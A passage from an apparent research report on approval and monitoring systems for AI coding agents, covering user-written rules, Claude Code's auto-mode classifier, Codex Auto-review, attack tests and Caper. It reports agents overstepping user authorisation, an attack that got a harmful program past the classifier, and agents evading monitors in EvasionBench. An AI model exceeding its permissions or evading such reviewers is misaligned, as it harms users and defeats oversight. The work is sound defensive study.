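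ToolFence also cannot protect a user whom the attacker has already deceived. In one banking task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The payment matched the request, so ToolFence allowed it. No rule based on where a value came from can catch this, although a limit on payments to new accounts might.

### When users write the rules

The systems above take their rules from developers, existing file permissions or the user's request. Some products instead let users write standing rules, such as "never delete anything". Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. All of them supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people whose refusals appear in the previous section were asked to approve each action, 44 saw only the actions that a model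 had flagged, and 35 wrote rules in advance.

The rule writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approved each action | Saw actions flagged by a model | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
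| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between actions, the rule writers' blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers saved little time overall and felt just as much in control as the others.

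Most of the participants' rules left the decision until the action came up. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about unrequested actions, and participants approved the action in 133 of them. If they had refused as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of unrequested actions, slightly more than those people did. The rules themselves therefore did no harm on balance. This group blocked less because its members approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

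Yan did not ask people for their reasons, so the study does not explain those answers. People who had just set rules may have felt that the system was already protecting them. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the rule writers saw fewer prompts than the people who approved everything. Systems such as PRUDENTIA reduce the number of prompts, but that may not by itself make people more careful with those that remain.

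Broad categories may explain why so many people chose "ask", but only in part. A ban on spending would have stopped an unwanted lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. A "never" rule for opening private information would not have blocked anything the user had requested, yet only 10 of the 35 chose it. People writing a rule do not know which cases it will cover, and "ask" looks like the cautious choice.

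The study needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the gap. Yan worked alone, and the tasks were simulated. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap was 25 points, so the extra recruits did not create it, but only 16 of those people wrote rules. The assistant took the unrequested actions on its own, without an attacker involved.

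Narrower rules might work better. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) describe a user who lets an agent search files to find prices in a sales folder. If the user chooses "always allow", the agent can later search the whole home directory without asking. Their system, Conleash, instead offers permission for only that file or folder, and for emails it can limit permission to a specific recipient and specific attachments. It turns each answer into a rule and asks again only when a tool call goes beyond that rule. Users can also ban actions outright, such as sending non-project files to outsiders, and Conleash enforces the ban even if the agent compresses the file first.

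In a test with 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, Conleash let 98.3 per cent of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4 per cent of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real sessions it caught 278 of 291. Of the 16 people who tried it, 15 preferred it to ordinary prompts. They granted its limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary system, which suggests people will commit to a rule when its scope is clear. But the reported results cover what participants chose and preferred, not whether they refused more harmful requests, which Yan's rule writers did badly.

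## Can another AI model decide instead of a person?

A second AI model can review requests at any hour without fatigue, and can judge things that a written rule cannot express, such as whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer this kind of review. In the companies' own tests, the reviewing models stopped most but not all harmful actions, and neither company calls its reviewer a guarantee.

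A model answers within seconds, so an unattended agent no longer has to wait for a person to approve its requests. But that wait also stops data theft when no one is there. Without it, the data leave as soon as the model wrongly approves a request, even at night.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each action. Anthropic describes a sequence of checks.

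1. Written rules. The software first applies any rules the user has set. A narrow permission, such as one to run a project's tests, stays in force. The software suspends permissions that would let the agent run any code it likes, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.
2. Exempt actions. Read-only tools run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. Anthropic's reason for exempting edits is that programmers can inspect them afterwards with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
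3. Fast filter. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block if in doubt.
4. Slower pass. If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons about it before answering. The action runs if this second pass clears it.
5. Refusal. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

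By default, the classifier treats everything outside the project folder and its linked code repositories as external. It also decides whether the user authorised the action itself or only a related goal. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Users can clear some blocks by naming the exact action and its target, but for data exfiltration Anthropic requires them to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

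Auto mode is less strict than a read-only default because the agent can change project files without approval. This matters when another program later acts on a changed file, as in the suspected route into Cline. The current rules partly address this by blocking the agent from committing or publishing a change that would send secrets out when an automated job runs it.

### What the classifier does not receive

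The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that a hijacked or overconfident agent cannot use them to sway the classifier. It also removes tool results, because planted text arrives in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier receives the tool call that would send the passwords but not the file, and the user's messages contain no request to send them.

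Withholding the agent's explanations and the tool results keeps the classifier more independent of the attacker than a reviewer that reads the same files as the agent. When Anthropic included them, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went too far. The classifier missed the fewest of these actions when Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

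The drawback is that the classifier has less evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts that ordinary software collects, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection. To succeed, an attack therefore has to hijack the agent despite any warning, then produce a tool call that the classifier classes as both safe and authorised.

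The classifier also enforces restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads them from the conversation each time, and Anthropic's documentation warns that compaction can remove them. Summer Yue attributed the loss of her inbox to the same problem. Anthropic recommends a written rule when the user needs a firm guarantee.

### When the classifier keeps refusing

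If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve further actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. This brings in a person when an agent keeps trying to do something it should not, but one careless approval can turn auto mode back on.

In March 2026, the software ended the run if it needed to ask a user and none was present. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent continues. A few mistaken refusals therefore no longer end an overnight run, but a hijacked agent gets more attempts.

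Unattended runs started from the command line now begin in Manual mode by default. This mode denies any call that needs approval but hasn't received it. The software also denies an action if the classifier doesn't return a usable answer.

### The error rates of March 2026

When Anthropic released auto mode, it published results from three sets of actions: ordinary tool calls by its own employees, real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and artificial attempts to send data out.

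| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower pass reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also let through 39 more exfiltration attempts. That is a reasonable trade for a programmer who would otherwise switch off the checks, but a worse one for somebody whose main concern is theft.

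The 17 per cent figure rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only cases that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

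The 5.7 per cent miss rate for exfiltration is the most relevant figure for the inbox theft, although the attempts in that test came from coding work. If a hijacked agent made 50 requests to send private data, a classifier with that miss rate would let through about three. If the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 95 per cent.

The miss rate can also be far higher when requests are ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel old jobs when only some of them belonged to the user. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 142 unauthorised changes, and 115 of them (81.0 per cent) went through. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. The classifier allowed 64 (70.3 per cent) of the 91 unauthorised changes it did check.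 It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised changes it checked.

Ji and colleagues caution that their rate and Anthropic's 17 per cent are not comparable, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test included no attacker and no attempt to steal data. It does show how much the error rate depends on how clearly the user has said what they want.

### Codex's Auto-review

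OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026, which relies more on a sandbox. The sandbox limits which files Codex can change and whether it can use the network, and a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user a question in three.

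Approval rates show little about judgement, whether the rate is a model's 99 per cent or a person's 97 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also tested the reviewer on synthetic dangerous actions. It refused 90.3 per cent of the overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and tampering were included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed were not serious. Anthropic used different tests, so the two products cannot be ranked by these figures.

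The Codex reviewer also receives different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but planted text can reach it. In its own attack tests, OpenAI found cases in which the reviewer could be misled, but it does not say what misled the reviewer.

Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks it again and may still refuse. This permission is narrower than resuming auto mode with one click.

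Auto-review cannot catch harmful actions that the sandbox allows, because the reviewer receives only requests to go outside it. If the sandbox permits network access to the wrong destination, an agent could send data there without any review.

### Three later tests of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic published another test of the classifier alongside the experiment in which the classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands and paid testers refused few of them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had received and on others that it had not. Across both sets, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from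 12 to 7 per cent.

The unseen attacks are better evidence because a developer can fix the failures it has been shown. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on unseen attacks was also 12 per cent at the start, it would have fallen to about 8 per cent, so most of the improvement seems to hold for attacks the developer had not been shown. Anthropic does not say who paid for the pilot or which version Apollo tested, and it warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use.

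Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

This comparison covers real work, which none of the experiments do, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If auto mode led to more flags for trivial reasons, its share of serious cases would fall without any improvement in safety. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it compared.

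The third test dealt with prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 scenarios ten times each on Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the loss of private data.

| Agent | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
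| The same Claude models, with checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the zero as a result for auto mode, but the second row shows that the models resisted almost every attack without it. An average of 0.09 per cent is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The test is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works, though it is strong evidence that the Claude models resist these attacks. Auto-review's effect is easier to see, because successful attacks on Codex fell from 137 in 720 to 42.

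Repeating a scenario ten times also adds less information than testing ten new ones. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks and none succeeded, about 4 per cent of other scenarios could still work. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so nobody had tuned them to defeat auto mode. It also built the browser connection that both products used, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own versions. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the result.

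### From preview to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Willison's post of the same title (2026) dates the release to 24 March. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, but Enterprise customers and developers who paid for direct access still had to turn it on.

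That exception lasted a few weeks. Aleinikov (2026) reported in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on 28 September that auto mode was the default from version 2.1.283. The current documentation confirms this for interactive terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions on every plan. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and Team plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week. Anthropic was to email Enterprise administrators before their default changed.

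### An attack that the classifier allowed

On 26 August, twelve days after the change of default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that made Claude Opus 5 run a harmful program in auto mode. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the cleanup command. Willison (2026) remarks in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the safety mechanism had become part of the failure. A classifier can treat stopping a program as destructive when it lacks information about the agent's reason for doing so.

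Willison gives Rehberger's success rate as 80 per cent, but the samples were tiny. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that one version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that another worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second. These runs are enough to prove that the attack works, but too few to estimate how often.

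The result does not contradict the zero that Trajectory Labs reported, because its 72 scenarios did not include this attack. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed planted instructions. Crosley explains that each step looked reasonable and the harm came from their combination. Hossain and colleagues studied similar cumulative violations, which checking one call at a time tends to miss.

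Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which did not treat it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is isolation from the operating system and limits on network access. The position is sound, but users who had just read about a perfect score against prompt injection could easily have expected more protection.

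Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing connections, monitoring them, and keeping passwords out of their reach. Willison considers a sandbox the only safe choice where an attacker might take an interest. But a sandboxed agent usually needs some connections to be useful, and something still has to judge what goes through them. Crosley therefore advises keeping auto mode on inside the sandbox.

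An agent may also evade a reviewer without any attacker involved. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 test in which agents could finish their tasks only by taking an action that a monitor forbade. With the best of three tries counted, agents attempted to evade the monitor in up to 98 per cent of cases and succeeded in up to 88 per cent. Because the tasks could not be finished any other way, the rates should be lower in ordinary work.

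Anthropic tightened auto mode in September. The classifier now blocks more attempts to obtain a machine's own credentials or reach the internet by indirect routes. Claude Code also asks the user before the agent first reads a file outside the project, except in unattended runs. Crosley points out that Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

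### Finding out why an action ran

Users can learn little about individual decisions. When the classifier blocks something, Claude Code usually shows only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and adds the action to a list of recent denials. The list helps users correct mistaken refusals, but it omits the actions the classifier allowed, which a user would want to examine after a theft. Users can print the full rules, but can't see from them how the classifier applied a rule to a particular command. Codex is somewhat more open, since its reviewer gives a reason for each decision and OpenAI publishes the policy the reviewer follows.

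Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Users can add a rule that requires their approval for chosen commands while auto mode handles the rest. Such a rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss the same action written differently. An organisation that wants to rule out an action altogether should use a deny rule, which applies before the classifier and which employees cannot override.

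### Judging what a command does

Every reviewer described so far has to predict what a command will do. The prediction can fail even when the reviewer reads the command correctly, because a short command may start a program that the reviewer has not examined. The same command to clear old build files could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes an alternative system called Caper. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the agent's command in it with the network disconnected. Ordinary software records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise,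 it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. In the first, SABER, the obvious way to carry out a legitimate request causes harm, such as leaking a password. In the second, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each dangerous task in this set has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Harm in 682 SABER tasks | Harm in 102 hidden-damage tasks | Safe twins blocked |
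|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode with a substitute classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in a simpler agent | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest to compare because both used Claude Code with the same agent model and the same reviewing model. But the reviewing model came from OpenAI, so the results do not measure the classifier that Anthropic's customers use. Each system also attempted each task only once.

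Seeing a tool's actual effects helped Caper's reviewing model more than being strict did, because only the observed effects let it tell dangerous tools from harmless ones. Without the report of those effects, the reviewer allowed harm in 17.6 per cent of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8 per cent of their safe twins. When the researchers had a model predict the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9 per cent, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins.

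Caper adds little delay. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the effects report, and the sandbox added half a second to each approved command. But Caper covers only shell commands, and it observes a single run, so it could miss a program that behaves differently the next time. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who knew how Caper worked. Caper's reviewer also receives tool results and text from the effects report, so planted text could reach the reviewer, as it can in Codex.

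Caper's main strength against data theft is its disconnected network. Before any data leaves, the reviewer can learn that a program read a password file and then tried to contact an outside server. The disconnected network is also the main limit. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email, so Caper cannot try a real send before deciding whether to allow it. An approved message would have to be sent in a separate step, and the reviewer would have to judge it by its recipient and contents.
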